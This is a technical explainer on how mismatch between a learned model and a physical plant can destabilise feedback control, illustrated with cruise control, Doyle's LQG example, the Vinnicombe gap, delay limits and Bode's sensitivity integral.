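# Model mismatch in learned control: how gaps in a learned model can destabilise a physical plant

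## How a learned model is used to control a physical plant

A learned controller is software that steers a machine using what it has learned from data, such as recorded flights, test drives, months of factory operation or long simulator runs. Most learned controllers depend on a model, a mathematical description used to predict what the machine will do next. Control engineers call the machine the plant, whether it is an aircraft, a robot arm or a chemical reactor. Model mismatch is any difference between the model's behaviour and the plant's. Some mismatch is always present, and much of it is harmless. But the controller acts on the plant and then reacts to the plant's response, measured by sensors, and a small error can grow in this feedback loop until the plant oscillates or runs out of control.

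Engineers began identifying linear dynamic systems from measurements in the late 1950s (Schoukens and Ljung, 2019, *Nonlinear System Identification*). Machine learning later brought far more flexible functions and far more data. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) reviews recent work through a series of invited sessions at the Conference on Decision and Control, a yearly meeting of control researchers. Since 2016, the series has hosted 30 sessions with 182 papers from more than 100 institutions, though only 38 of the papers came with open code. The tutorial covers methods that learn a model of the plant, compute a controller directly from recorded data, or learn by trial and error or by imitation. Applications include quadrotors, racing cars, power electronics and the tapering of medication. A table of the stability and safety guarantees that each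 family of methods can offer lists "none intrinsic" for trial-and-error learning without a model.

### The plant and the loop around it

Cruise control has all the parts of a basic control system. The car is the plant. Its state is the set of quantities that, together with future inputs and disturbances, determine what it does next. A rough model of cruise control needs only the speed. The throttle setting is the input, and a hill is a disturbance. The controller measures the speed, compares it with the speed the driver chose and computes a new throttle setting. The car and controller form a closed loop because the throttle changes the speed, which the controller then uses to adjust the throttle. If the throttle were held fixed regardless of speed, the car would be running in open loop.

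Feedback can control a plant well even when much about the plant is unknown. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008), a standard textbook, describes a simulated cruise controller that had to take a car from 25 to 30 metres per second. The simulation varied the car's mass from 1,000 to 3,000 kilograms without changing the controller, and in every case the car reached the new speed within about five seconds. The controller worked without a value for the mass because it kept correcting the remaining error. *Feedback Systems* also identifies instability as the main drawback of feedback. An everyday example is the howl of a microphone turned up too high in a room.

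Digital controllers work in time steps, so it is convenient to write the plant as

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)) + w(k)

where k counts the steps, x is the state, u the input and w the noise, meaning gusts, bumps and other random pushes. The function f is the plant's dynamics. A controller, which the machine-learning literature calls a policy, is a rule that turns measurements into inputs. A learned model is a second function, f̂, that stands in for f. The designer works with f̂, and the plant follows f.

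### When the loop is stable

A loop is stable if small disturbances die out or stay small. In an unstable loop they grow. A plant with a single state variable is enough to show where the line falls:

x(k+1) = a x(k) + b u(k)

Here x is the deviation from the target, a says what becomes of that deviation in one step if nobody intervenes, and b says how strongly the input acts. Let the controller push back in proportion to the deviation, u(k) = −K x(k), where K is the gain. Substituting gives

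x(k+1) = (a − bK) x(k)

Each step multiplies the deviation by a − bK, so after n steps the deviation is (a − bK)ⁿ times its starting value. It shrinks toward zero if the absolute value of a − bK is below 1 and grows if that value is above 1.

If a = 1.2 and b = 1, the deviation grows by 20% a step without control and is about six times as large after ten steps. The Wright brothers' Flyer was also unstable without control, so the pilot had to correct it continuously. A gain of 0.7 multiplies the deviation by 0.5 at each step, leaving about a thousandth of it after ten steps. A gain of 2.3 multiplies it by −1.1, so each correction overshoots the target by more than the error it was meant to remove, and the plant swings from side to side with growing amplitude.

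If no single push from noise exceeds W, the deviation in a stable loop eventually stays within W / (1 − |a − bK|). This bound is 2W when |a − bK| is 0.5 and 20W when it is 0.95, so a stable loop can still be too close to instability to be useful.

With several state variables, a, b and K become matrices A, B and K, and the loop is stable when the spectral radius of A − BK (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues) is below 1. For nonlinear plants, a test like this usually holds only near one operating point.

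### Fitting the model

The raw material is a record of states, inputs and the states that followed. The usual method picks the model that minimises the one-step prediction error over the N recorded steps:

(1/N) Σ ‖x(j+1) − f̂(x(j), u(j))‖²

Least squares fits a linear model with a single formula, provided the data are varied enough. For a neural network, a training algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Many designers keep the physics they trust and learn only the rest. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) organise their review, *Safe Learning in Robotics*, around this split between a known nominal part and an unknown part.

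Some models also estimate their own uncertainty, which helps only if the assumptions behind the estimate are sound. Schoellig and colleagues show this in a small example where a model predicts a wavy terrain profile across a stretch with no measurements. A model built from waves of the right period predicted the terrain well, but one built from the wrong components was inaccurate, and its stated uncertainty was too narrow to reveal the error.

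The error formula measures the model's average accuracy on the recorded steps and does not include the controller that will later use the model. Stability, however, depends on a − bK.

### What the model is for

The most direct way to use the model is to compute a controller from it once, before operation, by solving for a gain using the estimates of a and b. A common choice is the linear-quadratic regulator, whose gain minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared inputs. Computing the gain as if the estimates were exact is called certainty equivalence.

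Model predictive control (MPC) runs the model while the plant operates. At each step the software plans a sequence of inputs over a short horizon, applies the first one, measures the new state and plans again. Replanning repairs some of the damage from a bad prediction, since a measurement replaces the predicted state at every step, but it does not repair all of it. In a simulation by Schoellig and colleagues, a car with a speed limit planned its route over learned terrain. The car broke the limit when the planner treated the model's average prediction as exact.

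A designer can also train a policy inside the model. In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial and error to increase its reward, and it typically needs a very large number of trials. Running these on hardware would be slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, so designers run them in the learned model instead. A hand-built simulator is also an approximate model f̂, because its masses, friction coefficients and motor delays are estimates and its equations leave things out. A policy trained in it is tuned to f̂, just as it would be if f̂ were a neural network. Designers often vary the simulator's parameters at random during training, a technique known as domain randomisation. Schoellig and colleagues judge that this compensates for part of the mismatch but reduces performance by an amount that is hard to work out in advance.

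Finally, the software can update the model while the plant runs. Adaptive control, the classical method, assumes a known formula and adjusts its unknown parameters as measurements arrive. Brunke and colleagues point out that such schemes tend to overfit the latest observations and generally are not guaranteed to find the true values. Newer methods may refit a much larger model, in some cases only when its predictions become poor enough. Each update changes the control loop, so learning can itself destabilise a plant that was under control.

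Some controllers compute inputs directly from recorded trajectories instead of fitting an explicit model, but they still make an assumption about the plant. Schoellig and colleagues tried one such method on their simulated car. On flat ground, where the car's dynamics are linear, it matched MPC with the exact model using only 51 recorded samples. On bumpy ground with noisy measurements, it needed more data and an error remained, because the basic version of the method treats the plant as linear.

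### Four kinds of mismatch

A learned model can have the right form but the wrong parameters. For example, a cruise controller's model might assume a mass of 3,000 kilograms for a car that weighs 1,000, so the real car responds to the throttle three times as strongly as the model predicts. Without drag, a = 1. If the gain is chosen so that the model predicts the speed error will be multiplied by 0.5 at each step, the real factor is 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5, which is jerky but stable. With a higher gain, for which the model predicts a factor of 0.2, the real factor is 1 − 3 × 0.8 = −1.4, and the speed error grows by 40% a step. The error in the mass is the same in both cases, but the higher gain makes the real system unstable.

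**Unmodelled dynamics** are behaviour that no setting of the model's parameters can reproduce. Schoukens and Ljung describe a hydraulically driven crane for which the best linear model reached a fit of only 42%, too poor for control design. Adding a flexible curve between the input pressure and the rest of the model raised the fit to 72%. The curve was essentially a saturation. Past a certain point, more pressure produced hardly any more force, which a linear model cannot reproduce with any choice of coefficients.

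Distribution shift occurs when the plant visits states and inputs with frequencies different from those in the training data. Schoukens and Ljung give the example of a wet clutch, a device in tractors and other off-road machines that transmits torque through fluid and friction plates. Engineers fitted models to it using random test signals whose amplitudes followed a bell curve. But the control design required tall, brief spikes of current to fill the clutch quickly. The models failed completely on those inputs, and some of the simulations became unstable. The remedy was a new test signal that imitated the spikes with small variations.

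A model that is accurate when it is made can become wrong if the plant later changes. When a robot arm picks up a load of unknown weight, it no longer behaves like the empty arm used to collect the data. Worn bearings change a plant's behaviour gradually, while a broken propeller changes it immediately. Testing the model against the old data cannot reveal these changes, because the model still fits that data as well as before.

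These categories overlap. For example, the crane's linear model might seem adequate while the pressure stays low, but a shift to higher pressures would expose what it leaves out.

### Why more data cures noise and leaves structural error

Schoukens and Ljung divide a model's error into three parts. The first is noise in the next measurement, which even a perfect model could not predict. The second is random model error, which arises because noise in the training data shifts the model's parameters. The third is structural error, which would remain after fitting to an infinite amount of perfect data.

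Random error shrinks because the nudges cancel. For the plant x(j+1) = a x(j) + w(j), the least-squares estimate of a misses the true value by

Σ x(j) w(j) / Σ x(j)²

If the noise averages zero and is independent of the current state, the terms in the upper sum tend to cancel, while the lower sum grows with every sample. In a stable plant, the error falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of samples, so a hundred times the data gives about a tenth of the error.

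Structural error does not cancel out as more data is collected. Schoukens and Ljung illustrate this by fitting a straight line, y = au, to noise-free data from a system that follows y = arctan(u). The best slope depends on which inputs the experimenter used. If every input is plus or minus 0.1, the slope is 0.997. If every input is plus or minus 3, it is 0.416. More samples at the same inputs change neither slope, because each already gives the best line for those inputs. A controller that goes on to use other inputs therefore has the wrong line.

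Noise does not always cancel out. If it enters before a nonlinear part of the plant, it can leave a permanent bias. In Schoukens and Ljung's example, the output is (u + w)², which contains the term w². Because that term is never negative, it averages to the variance of the noise rather than to zero, however much data there is.

Structural error also makes the usual error bars unreliable, because the standard formulas hold only if what the model misses is unrelated to the input. Schoukens and Ljung report a wind-tunnel test in which engineers shook a wing at its root, measured the acceleration at its tip and fitted a linear model. The engineers did this with eight different random inputs, and the fitted models varied about three times as much from run to run as the formula predicted. When structural error dominates, Schoukens and Ljung advise measuring the spread from repeated experiments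 with different inputs.

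## Why a model can predict well and still destabilise the plant

As in the example of the cruise controller with the wrong mass, a model error that is harmless at one gain can destabilise the plant at a higher one. Even for a plant with a single state, the model's prediction error gives little indication of whether this will happen.

### One unknown number

Take the plant x(k+1) = a x(k) + b u(k) again. Suppose the designer knows a exactly but has only an estimate b̂ of how strongly the input acts. According to the model, the input u(k) = −(a/b̂) x(k) removes the whole deviation in one step. On the real plant it gives

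x(k+1) = a (1 − b/b̂) x(k)

The loop is stable if the relative error in b, |1 − b/b̂|, is below 1/a. That limit is about 91% for a = 1.1 and 33% for a = 3. If a is 0.5, the plant settles without control, and the real b can be almost three times the estimate.

The prediction error can be small even when the controlled plant is unstable. Suppose a = 3, b̂ = 1 and b = 1.4, and every recorded step starts from a deviation of about 1 with an input of about 0.01. The next state is about 3, and the model's prediction is off by 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004, a little over a tenth of a percent. The controller designed from this model applies an input of −3 to the same deviation. The model predicts a next state of zero, but the plant goes to −1.2, and each further step makes the deviation another 20% larger. With a = 1.1 and a controller designed the same way, the real b could exceed the estimate by 80%, twice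 the error in the first case, and the deviation would still shrink by 12% a step.

A gentler controller gives only limited protection against errors in b. For a = 3, a gain that multiplies the deviation by 0.5 in the model tolerates a real b up to 60% above the estimate, but only 20% below it, because too little correction also leaves an unstable plant unstable. A fixed gain K works only if b lies between (a − 1)/K and (a + 1)/K. For any K, the top of that range is twice the bottom when a = 3 and 21 times the bottom when a = 1.1.

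### Plants that look alike until the loop closes

With more complicated plants, the trouble can come from a part of the behaviour that hardly shows in the data. *Robust Performance*, a chapter of Åström and Murray's textbook, has a pair of plants that make the point well. It describes them by transfer functions, formulas in a variable s that capture how a linear plant responds to its input in continuous time:

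P₁ = 100 / (s + 1)

P₂ = 100 / ((s + 1)(0.025s + 1)²)

If the input jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the output of P₁ climbs smoothly to 100, covering 63% of the distance in the first second. P₂ has two extra lags of 0.025 seconds each, such as a motor or a sensor might add, so its output climbs to 100 about 0.05 seconds behind. In *When are two systems similar?*, a tutorial for JuliaControl's open-source control software, the two curves lie so close together that it would be hard to tell which plant produced a set of noisy measurements.

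The simplest possible controller outputs the target minus the measured output, which engineers call unit feedback. When it controls P₁, the error dies out within a few hundredths of a second. When it controls P₂, the output oscillates about seven times a second, and the swings double in size roughly every half second.

The extra lags destabilise the loop because it is so fast. A delay of a twentieth of a second is negligible in a response that takes several seconds, but it is longer than the P₁ loop's whole correction, so the controller is still pushing after the output has passed the target. The loop with P₂ is stable only up to a gain of about 84, and the plant has a gain of 100. JuliaControl notes that turning the controller down to a fifth of its strength makes the loop stable, and the gain could then rise more than fourfold before the loop became unstable again. P₁ is therefore an adequate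 model of P₂ for a slow controller, but relying on it for a fast one is dangerous.

A second pair from the same chapter behaves the opposite way. Replace P₂ with

P₃ = 100 / (s − 1)

Without feedback, P₃ is unstable. Ten seconds after the input jumps to 1, the output of P₁ has settled at 100 and that of P₃ has passed two million. Anyone who simulated P₃ to test it as a model of P₁ would reject it. But under unit feedback, P₁ becomes 100/(s + 101) and P₃ becomes 100/(s + 99). Both settle in a few hundredths of a second, at 0.99 and 1.01 times the target.

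Frank (2018) concludes from these pairs, in *Control Theory Tutorial*, that responses without feedback cannot show how a change in the plant will affect stability, so the comparison needs a measure designed for feedback.

### A distance between plants under feedback

The usual measure is the Vinnicombe gap, also called the ν-gap ("nu-gap"). It compares how two plants respond to sine waves. Feed a linear plant a sine wave of frequency ω, and its output settles into a sine wave of the same frequency. The complex number P(iω) records the change: its size is the amplification and its angle is the shift in timing. The distance between two plants is the largest value, over all frequencies, of

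|P₁(iω) − P₂(iω)| / √((1 + |P₁(iω)|²)(1 + |P₂(iω)|²))

The result always lies between 0 and 1. Unlike an ordinary prediction error, the formula weights errors most heavily at frequencies where the amplification is near 1, because of its denominator. If two plants amplify a wave 100 and 200 times with the same timing, the distance at that frequency is only 0.005, because feedback this strong holds the output near the target whichever number is right. If they amplify it 0.01 and 0.02 times, the distance is 0.01, because the loop hardly acts at that frequency. But if both have an amplification of 1 and opposite timing, the distance is 1.

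The gap between P₁ and P₂ is 0.89. (The textbook prints 0.98, but its formula gives 0.89, as does JuliaControl's code.) The two differ most at about ten cycles per second, where a slow test of the plant would contain almost no signal. The gap between P₁ and P₃ is 0.02.

The definition also has a side condition. Åström and Murray count certain unstable roots of 1 + P₁(s)P₁(−s) and 1 + P₂(s)P₁(−s), and if the counts differ, the gap is 1 by definition. This condition matters if, for example, the 100 in P₁ and P₃ becomes 0.1. The formula then gives a distance of only 0.2, even though unit feedback is now too weak to stabilise P₃, while P₁ remains stable. The counts differ in this case, so the gap is 1.

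The gap is useful because of a guarantee that the control theorist Glenn Vinnicombe proved. *Data-Driven Estimation of Vinnicombe metric* (Guerrero, Sandberg and Rojas, 2026) states it in terms of a stability margin. Disturbances enter the loop at the controller's input and output, and the loop amplifies them into movements of the plant's input and output. The margin is 1 divided by the largest such amplification, or 0 if the loop is unstable. For any number β, the gap between model and plant is at most β if and only if every controller with a margin above β on the model also stabilises the real plant.

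Unit feedback around P₁ has a margin of 0.71, so the guarantee covers P₃, whose gap from P₁ is 0.02, but not P₂, whose gap is 0.89. The loop with P₂ is indeed unstable. However, a loop can still be stable when the gap exceeds the margin. With the controller at a fifth of its strength, the margin on P₁ is only about 0.21, yet the loop with P₂ is stable. The "only if" half of the guarantee means that some controller with that margin would fail to stabilise P₂, not that all would.

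As a rule of thumb, Vinnicombe recommended keeping the gap below one third. *Distance measures, RS conditions and RP guarantees* (Papageorgiou and Lanzon, 2006) shows that a smaller distance guarantees a larger remaining margin and a smaller change in closed-loop performance.

A simpler test gives a separate tolerance for each frequency. If the model's error adds no instability of its own, the real loop is stable as long as the relative error in the plant's response stays below 1/|T(iω)| at every frequency, where T(iω) is the modelled closed loop's response from target to output. For a cruise controller, Åström and Murray find that the tightest tolerance is 87%, at 0.35 radians per second (one cycle every 18 seconds). At 5 radians per second, the model can be wrong by a factor of five. Crude models often suffice because they need to be moderately accurate only in the band where the loop's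 amplification passes through 1, and can be poor elsewhere. Plants with strong resonances are an exception, because their amplification can be large again at high frequencies.

Computing the gap requires knowing the real plant's dynamics, so Guerrero and colleagues estimate it from experiments. They feed the same input to the plant and the model, find the frequencies that contribute most to the gap, and put more of the next input's energy there. After enough rounds, the input concentrates near the worst frequency, and the input's size before rescaling gives the estimate. They use the early rounds, when the energy is still spread across frequencies, to check the side condition. In simulations of gas turbines, the estimates closely matched the values that standard software computed from the formulas. The method handles linear plants with one input and one output, and its theory assumes noise-free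 measurements, although the simulations include some noise.

Another approach is to account for the feedback loop when fitting the model. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) uses data from a plant already running under a known stabilising controller, and allows only models that this controller would also stabilise. The fitted model, like the plant, may still be unstable without the controller. This restriction rules out models that contradict the stability already observed, but it doesn't guarantee that a new, faster controller designed from the model will stabilise the plant. The new controller would need its own stability margin.

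### An optimal controller with almost no margin

Optimising a controller for a model does not guarantee a stability margin. John Doyle proved this in 1978 with a two-state example.

Theorists had shown that a linear-quadratic regulator has generous margins in continuous time if it measures every state. The loop stays stable if its input gain falls by less than half or rises by any amount. Real sensors usually measure only some of the states, so the standard remedy adds a Kalman filter, which estimates the full state by combining the model's predictions with noisy measurements. The combination, called a linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller, is optimal for the model, but Doyle showed that it has no guaranteed margin.

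His plant is

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + m u + w

y = x₁ + v

The only measurement is y. The noise w acts on the plant with intensity σ, and the measurement noise v has intensity 1. The actuator's real strength is m, which the model sets to exactly 1. The controller is designed to minimise the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², so a large q leads to tight control.

The optimal controller multiplies both estimated states by f = 2 + √(4 + q), and the filter corrects both estimates with a gain of d = 2 + √(4 + σ). Doyle then wrote out the characteristic polynomial of the whole loop, whose roots must all have negative real parts if the loop is to be stable. Its constant term is 1 + (1 − m)df, and this must be positive, so stability requires

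m < 1 + 1/(df)

With q = σ = 60, both square roots are 8 and d = f = 10. An actuator just over 1% stronger than the model assumes makes the loop unstable. The other stability conditions put the lower limit at about 7% below the assumed strength. With q = σ = 9,600, d and f are both 100, and the tolerance on the upper side is 0.01%. Increasing q and σ further can make the margin as small as one likes. Even as q and σ approach zero, d and f approach 4, and the upper tolerance is still only 6.25%.

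The mismatch enters through the filter, which predicts how the state should respond to each command, assuming that m = 1. If the actuator is slightly stronger, the filter's estimates are wrong, the controller reacts to them, and the high gains of the filter and controller amplify the error around the loop. Simulating the controller on its own model would never reveal this, because m is 1 in the model. Doyle added that engineers had often raised q or the assumed noise, hoping to make a design less sensitive to error, but in this example both changes make it more sensitive.

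The example assumes that the noise pushes both states by exactly the same amount, which is unusual. If the designer tunes the filter for very strong noise entering where the input does, the loop recovers most of the margin that full measurement would give. The fragility can therefore often be fixed, but the designer has to check for it because an optimal design isn't necessarily robust.

Åström and Murray give a milder example from an ordinary steering problem. They design a controller for a car's lateral position using a state estimator much like Doyle's filter, and choose settings that make the loop settle quickly with little oscillation in the model. An error of about 8% in the plant's response, at the worst frequency and in the worst direction, would make the loop unstable. The loop also amplifies some disturbances by a factor of 13. They fix this by matching one of the loop's settling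 rates to a slow feature of the car's dynamics, which lowers the worst amplification to a factor of 1.34.

### A 3% error in one matrix entry

A design that measures every state is still vulnerable to model error, because the classical margins cover a change in the input gain but guarantee little against errors in individual entries of the matrices A and B. *Finite Time Identification in Unstable Linear Systems* (Faradonbeh, Tewari and Michailidis, 2017) gives an example with three states and two inputs. When the designer knows the matrices exactly, the closed loop has a spectral radius of 0.22, so deviations eventually shrink to less than a quarter of their size at every step and the design looks very safe.

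They then computed the controller from slightly wrong matrices and applied it to the true plant. Random errors in all the entries, amounting to 5% of the size of the whole matrix, could make the loop unstable. An error in just one entry, amounting to 3% of the size of the whole matrix, could also make it unstable. If that entry is small, the error may be a large fraction of its value.

A made-up loop with two states shows one way that a loop with a spectral radius of 0.22 can be so fragile. Let the closed-loop matrix have rows (0.2, 10) and (0, 0.2), so that both eigenvalues are 0.2. If the zero changes to 0.064, which is less than 1% of the largest entry, the eigenvalues become 1 and −0.6, and the loop is on the edge of instability. The original loop's response over time gives some warning of this. Started at (0, 1), it goes to (10, 0.2), then (4, 0.04), then (1.2, 0.008), so a deviation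 grows tenfold before it dies out. The spectral radius gives only the eventual rate of decay, and a loop with large temporary growth can turn a small error into a large one before that decay sets in.

### When treating the model as exact works

These examples might seem to rule out certainty equivalence, but it has a good defence, at least for linear plants. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, prove that it stabilises the real plant once the errors in the estimated matrices are small enough, and that the price of the remaining error is low. If the errors in A and B are at most ε, the resulting cost J satisfies

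J − J* ≤ C ε²

where J* is the cost of the best controller for the true plant and C is a constant that depends on the plant and on the weights in the cost. Halving the error cuts the bound on the excess cost to a quarter.

The argument has three steps. First, an error of ε in the matrices shifts the solution of the Riccati equation by an amount roughly proportional to ε. The designer computes the gain from this solution, so the gain shifts in proportion. Second, a small enough shift in the gain leaves the closed loop stable. Third, the cost curve is flat at its minimum, where the true best gain lies, so a small error in the gain raises the cost only roughly in proportion to the square of that error.

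For the plant from the previous section with a = 1.2 and b = 1, the best gain is 0.794 when squared deviation and squared input have equal weights. A gain 10% too high raises the cost by 1.1%, and one 20% too high raises it by 4.1%, nearly four times as much. But the cost grows without limit as the gain rises towards 2.2, and above 2.2 the loop is unstable.

What counts as "small enough" depends on the plant and the task. In the bounds of Mania and colleagues, the permitted error shrinks for several reasons:

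- The best possible loop settles slowly, or lets deviations grow a great deal before they die out.
- The inputs have little influence over some of the states, so steering takes a large effort.
- The matrices, the gain or the achievable cost are large.
- The cost weights some deviations or inputs far more heavily than others.

No single error threshold works for all plants. For example, a plant might have a = 1 and a small positive b, while its model has a = 1 and b = 0. The error can be arbitrarily small, but the control input has no effect in the model, so there is no certainty-equivalent controller to compute.

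The proven thresholds are also very conservative. For the plant with a = 1.2 and b = 1, the general theorem guarantees stability only if the errors in a and b are below about 0.0005. But if a is known exactly, the controller computed from the model stabilises the plant for any estimate of b between 0.2 and 5.8. The theorem explains how performance depends on model error when that error is small, but its constants are not a specification for how accurate a model has to be.

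Certainty equivalence and robust design, which allows for model error from the start, are more closely matched than the quadratic law suggests. Mania and colleagues compare their result with an earlier robust method by Dean and colleagues, for which the excess cost shrinks only in proportion to ε. Certainty equivalence has the better guarantee for small errors, and earlier experiments by Dean and colleagues are consistent with this. But the robust method's guarantee extends to larger errors. For the same one-state plant, it holds up to an error of about 0.066, more than a hundred times the limit for certainty equivalence. The case for robust design is therefore strong when the model is moderately uncertain, and it weakens as data accumulate and the error falls.

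Doyle's counterexample is consistent with all of this. Mania and colleagues extend their result to controllers that estimate the state from partial measurements, the kind Doyle studied, and address his result directly. Doyle showed that no single gain margin is guaranteed for every plant. The error threshold in Mania and colleagues' result depends on the plant and the cost function, and it shrinks as the controller and filter gains grow. In Doyle's example those gains grow without limit as q and σ increase, so one would expect the permitted error to vanish along with the margin.

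A more serious restriction is that ε measures errors in the entries of A and B, so it applies only if the plant has the same form as the model. Any model of the same form as P₁ omits the extra lags of P₂, which are then unmodelled dynamics. A designer could therefore estimate both of that model's parameters as precisely as the data allow and still build a loop whose oscillations grow.

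## Dynamics the model leaves out: fast modes, delays and actuator limits

The two extra lags in P₂ are typical of what learned models omit. Motors take time to build up torque, commands and measurements take time to travel, gears and frames flex, and every actuator has a maximum force and speed. Like the two lags, these effects can be left out with little harm until the controller reacts quickly or commands more than the actuator can deliver.

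### How fast behaviour drops out of a model

Slow sampling is one reason a learned model leaves out fast dynamics. The loop with P₂ oscillates about seven times a second under unit feedback. In data recorded at ten samples a second, this oscillation looks the same as one at three cycles a second, because both pass through the same values at the recorded instants. A lag that dies out before the next sample leaves hardly any trace in the data.

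A model can also have too few state variables. Suppose each input takes three steps to reach the plant:

x(k+1) = a x(k) + b u(k − 3)

The true state now includes the three inputs still in transit. A model that receives only x(k) and u(k) cannot account for them, whatever its parameters, but it may still fit the data well. For example, if the input changes by 1% a step, using u(k) in place of u(k − 3) gives an input error of only about 3%.

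Delays are hard to detect with slow inputs. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms via Simulator-Side Dynamics Normalization* (2026) compares the measured response of a robot leg's actuators with models that have one parameter wrong. Wrong damping shows up mainly at low frequencies and wrong inertia at high ones, while a wrong delay causes a phase error that grows with frequency. The leg's 3-millisecond delay shifts a 1 Hz sine wave by about 1 degree, which is easy to miss, but shifts a 50 Hz one by 54 degrees.

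Some of the relevant quantities have no sensor. *Contact-UAN* (2026), which trains humanoid robots for tasks that depend on contact forces, notes that many humanoids cannot reliably measure the torque their joints deliver. Without reliable torque measurements, designers cannot directly fit a model that predicts actual torque from commanded torque.

Hand-built simulators often leave out the same dynamics by assumption. In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained a four-legged robot in a physics engine where motor commands took effect immediately and sensors reported the result without delay.

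### A test for errors that grow with frequency

The previous section gave a tolerance for the relative error in a plant's response at each frequency. Engineers usually derive it from a description called multiplicative uncertainty:

P = P_model (1 + WΔ)

Here W is a known function of frequency that sets how large the relative error may be. It is typically small at low frequencies and rises above 1 (an error of 100%) where the model stops being useful. Δ is the unknown part. The designer assumes only that it is stable and has size at most 1 at every frequency, so it covers any combination of lags, delays and flexing within the limit set by W.

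Let C be the controller, L = P_model C the modelled loop, and T = L/(1 + L) the modelled response from target to output, also called the complementary sensitivity. The real loop is on the edge of instability if, at some frequency,

1 + L(1 + WΔ) = 0

The left side factors into (1 + L)(1 + TWΔ). The first factor is never zero, because the controller stabilises the model. The second is zero only if TWΔ = −1, which cannot happen if

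|W(iω) T(iω)| < 1 at every frequency ω

Suppose the error grows gradually from zero to its full size. The loop starts out stable and could become unstable only by passing through the edge of instability. It never reaches that edge, so it stays stable. This is called the small-gain test because T and WΔ can be viewed as a loop of their own, in which a signal shrinks on every trip round.

With P₁ as the model and P₂ as the plant, the relative error reaches 100% at about 28 radians per second. Under unit feedback, the error times |T| peaks at about 1.03, so the test fails, and the loop is indeed unstable. With the controller gain cut to a fifth, the product peaks at about 0.58, so the test guarantees stability, which the Vinnicombe gap did not.

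As with the gap, failing the test means only that some Δ of the permitted size would destabilise the loop. The plant may not contain that Δ, so the real loop may still be stable.

### A delay the model ignores

An integrator is a plant whose input sets its rate of change, dx/dt = u, as when a valve fills a tank. Its transfer function is 1/s. With feedback u = −kx, the deviation x decays as e^(−kt), so in this model the loop is stable for every positive k, and a larger k only makes the decay faster.

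Suppose the real input arrives τ seconds late. The relative error is then e^(−iωτ) − 1, whose size is at most ωτ, so the designer can choose W = τs. The model's closed-loop response is T = k/(s + k), which gives

|WT| = ωτk / √(ω² + k²) < kτ

The small-gain test therefore guarantees stability for kτ below 1.

The exact limit comes from the delayed equation, whose solutions e^(st) satisfy s + k e^(−sτ) = 0. At the edge of instability, s = iω. The real part requires cos(ωτ) = 0, so ωτ = π/2, and the imaginary part then gives k = ω. The loop is therefore stable for kτ below π/2, or about 1.57. Much of the difference between this limit and the test's limit comes from the crude bound on the error. With the error's exact size, 2|sin(ωτ/2)|, the test guarantees stability up to a kτ of about 1.48.

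For a delay of 20 milliseconds, the simple test allows gains up to 50 per second, but the true limit is about 79. At a gain of 100, the model predicts the deviation will shrink by nearly two thirds every 0.01 seconds. Instead, the plant oscillates about 13 times a second, and the oscillations double in size every 0.08 seconds.

T stays close to 1 up to a frequency of about k and then falls. Doubling the controller's speed therefore doubles the range of frequencies over which the model must be reasonably accurate. A model that was good enough for the slower controller may have been trained on no data from the added frequencies.

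In simulations of a humanoid with 37 joint motions, the tolerable delay depended strongly on the task. The survey *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) reports this work by Zhu and colleagues, in which a remote server controlled the robot over a network. The robot could balance with a constant delay of up to 40 milliseconds, but could walk with a delay of only up to 3 milliseconds. When the robot computed the urgent corrections itself and left the slow calculations to the server, the limits rose to 90 milliseconds for balancing and 25 for walking.

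The delay on a real robot is the sum of delays from perception, state estimation, the policy's own computation, communication and actuation (*Physical AI*, 2026). *Booster Gym* (2025) reports 9 to 12 milliseconds between sending a command to a humanoid and the joint beginning to move. On another humanoid, the Unitree G1, *From Language to Locomotion* (2025) reports 18 to 30 milliseconds for transmitting commands alone. With a delay of 30 milliseconds, the integrator would be stable only at gains below about 52 per second, but in a simulator without delay it would be stable however high the gain.

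### Bode's integral and the cost of an unstable plant

For an unstable plant, slowing the controller down is not always an option, because it has to act before the deviation grows too large. Hendrik Bode's work on feedback amplifiers in the 1930s and 1940s led to a formula for how tight this squeeze is. It uses the sensitivity

S(iω) = 1 / (1 + L(iω))

|S| is the ratio of a disturbance's effect with feedback to its effect without feedback. Where |S| is 0.1, feedback removes nine tenths of that effect, and where it is 2, feedback doubles it. A large |S| also means that L is close to −1, the value at which the loop is on the edge of instability.

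If the loop's response falls off fast enough at high frequencies, then

∫₀^∞ ln|S(iω)| dω = π Σ Re(p)

where the sum runs over the loop's unstable poles p, which give the growth rates of its unstable motions. For a stable loop the right side is zero, so suppressing disturbances at some frequencies means amplifying them at others. For an unstable plant the right side is positive, and there is more amplification than suppression. No controller can avoid this, however the designer arrives at it.

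Ruth, Lebsock and Dennehy, in *What's New is What's Old*, worked out the trade-off for a reaction wheel, a spinning wheel that turns a satellite. They raised the controller's bandwidth, roughly the highest frequency at which it responds well, from half its nominal value to one and a half times nominal. The peak of |S| rose from 1.34 to 3.29, and the extra gain that the loop could tolerate fell from a factor of about 5 to about 1.6. The faster design rejected slow disturbances better but handled disturbances at slightly higher frequencies worse.

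Stein (1989), in *Respect the Unstable*, a lecture to control engineers, argued that real hardware prevents a designer from spreading the amplification thinly enough over high frequencies to make it harmless, although this is possible in theory over an infinite range. Spreading it thinly requires precise control of the loop's response over a huge range, and every plant has a frequency beyond which the model no longer describes it well. In the printed version, Stein (2003) calls this frequency the available bandwidth and links it to multiplicative uncertainty, since the relative error stays well below 1 only up to that point. Nearly all the amplification has to occur below this frequency.

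Suppose |S| has a constant value M up to the available bandwidth Ω and equals 1 beyond it. Then Bode's integral gives Ω ln M = πp, or

M = e^(πp/Ω)

Stein's first example is a broomstick balanced on a hand. If all the mass is at the top of a stick of length ℓ, then p = √(g/ℓ), where g is gravitational acceleration, so shorter sticks fall faster. A person can react usefully up to about two cycles a second. By the formula, M is about 2.2 for a one-metre stick and 4.8 for a 25-centimetre stick, which small imperfections are enough to topple.

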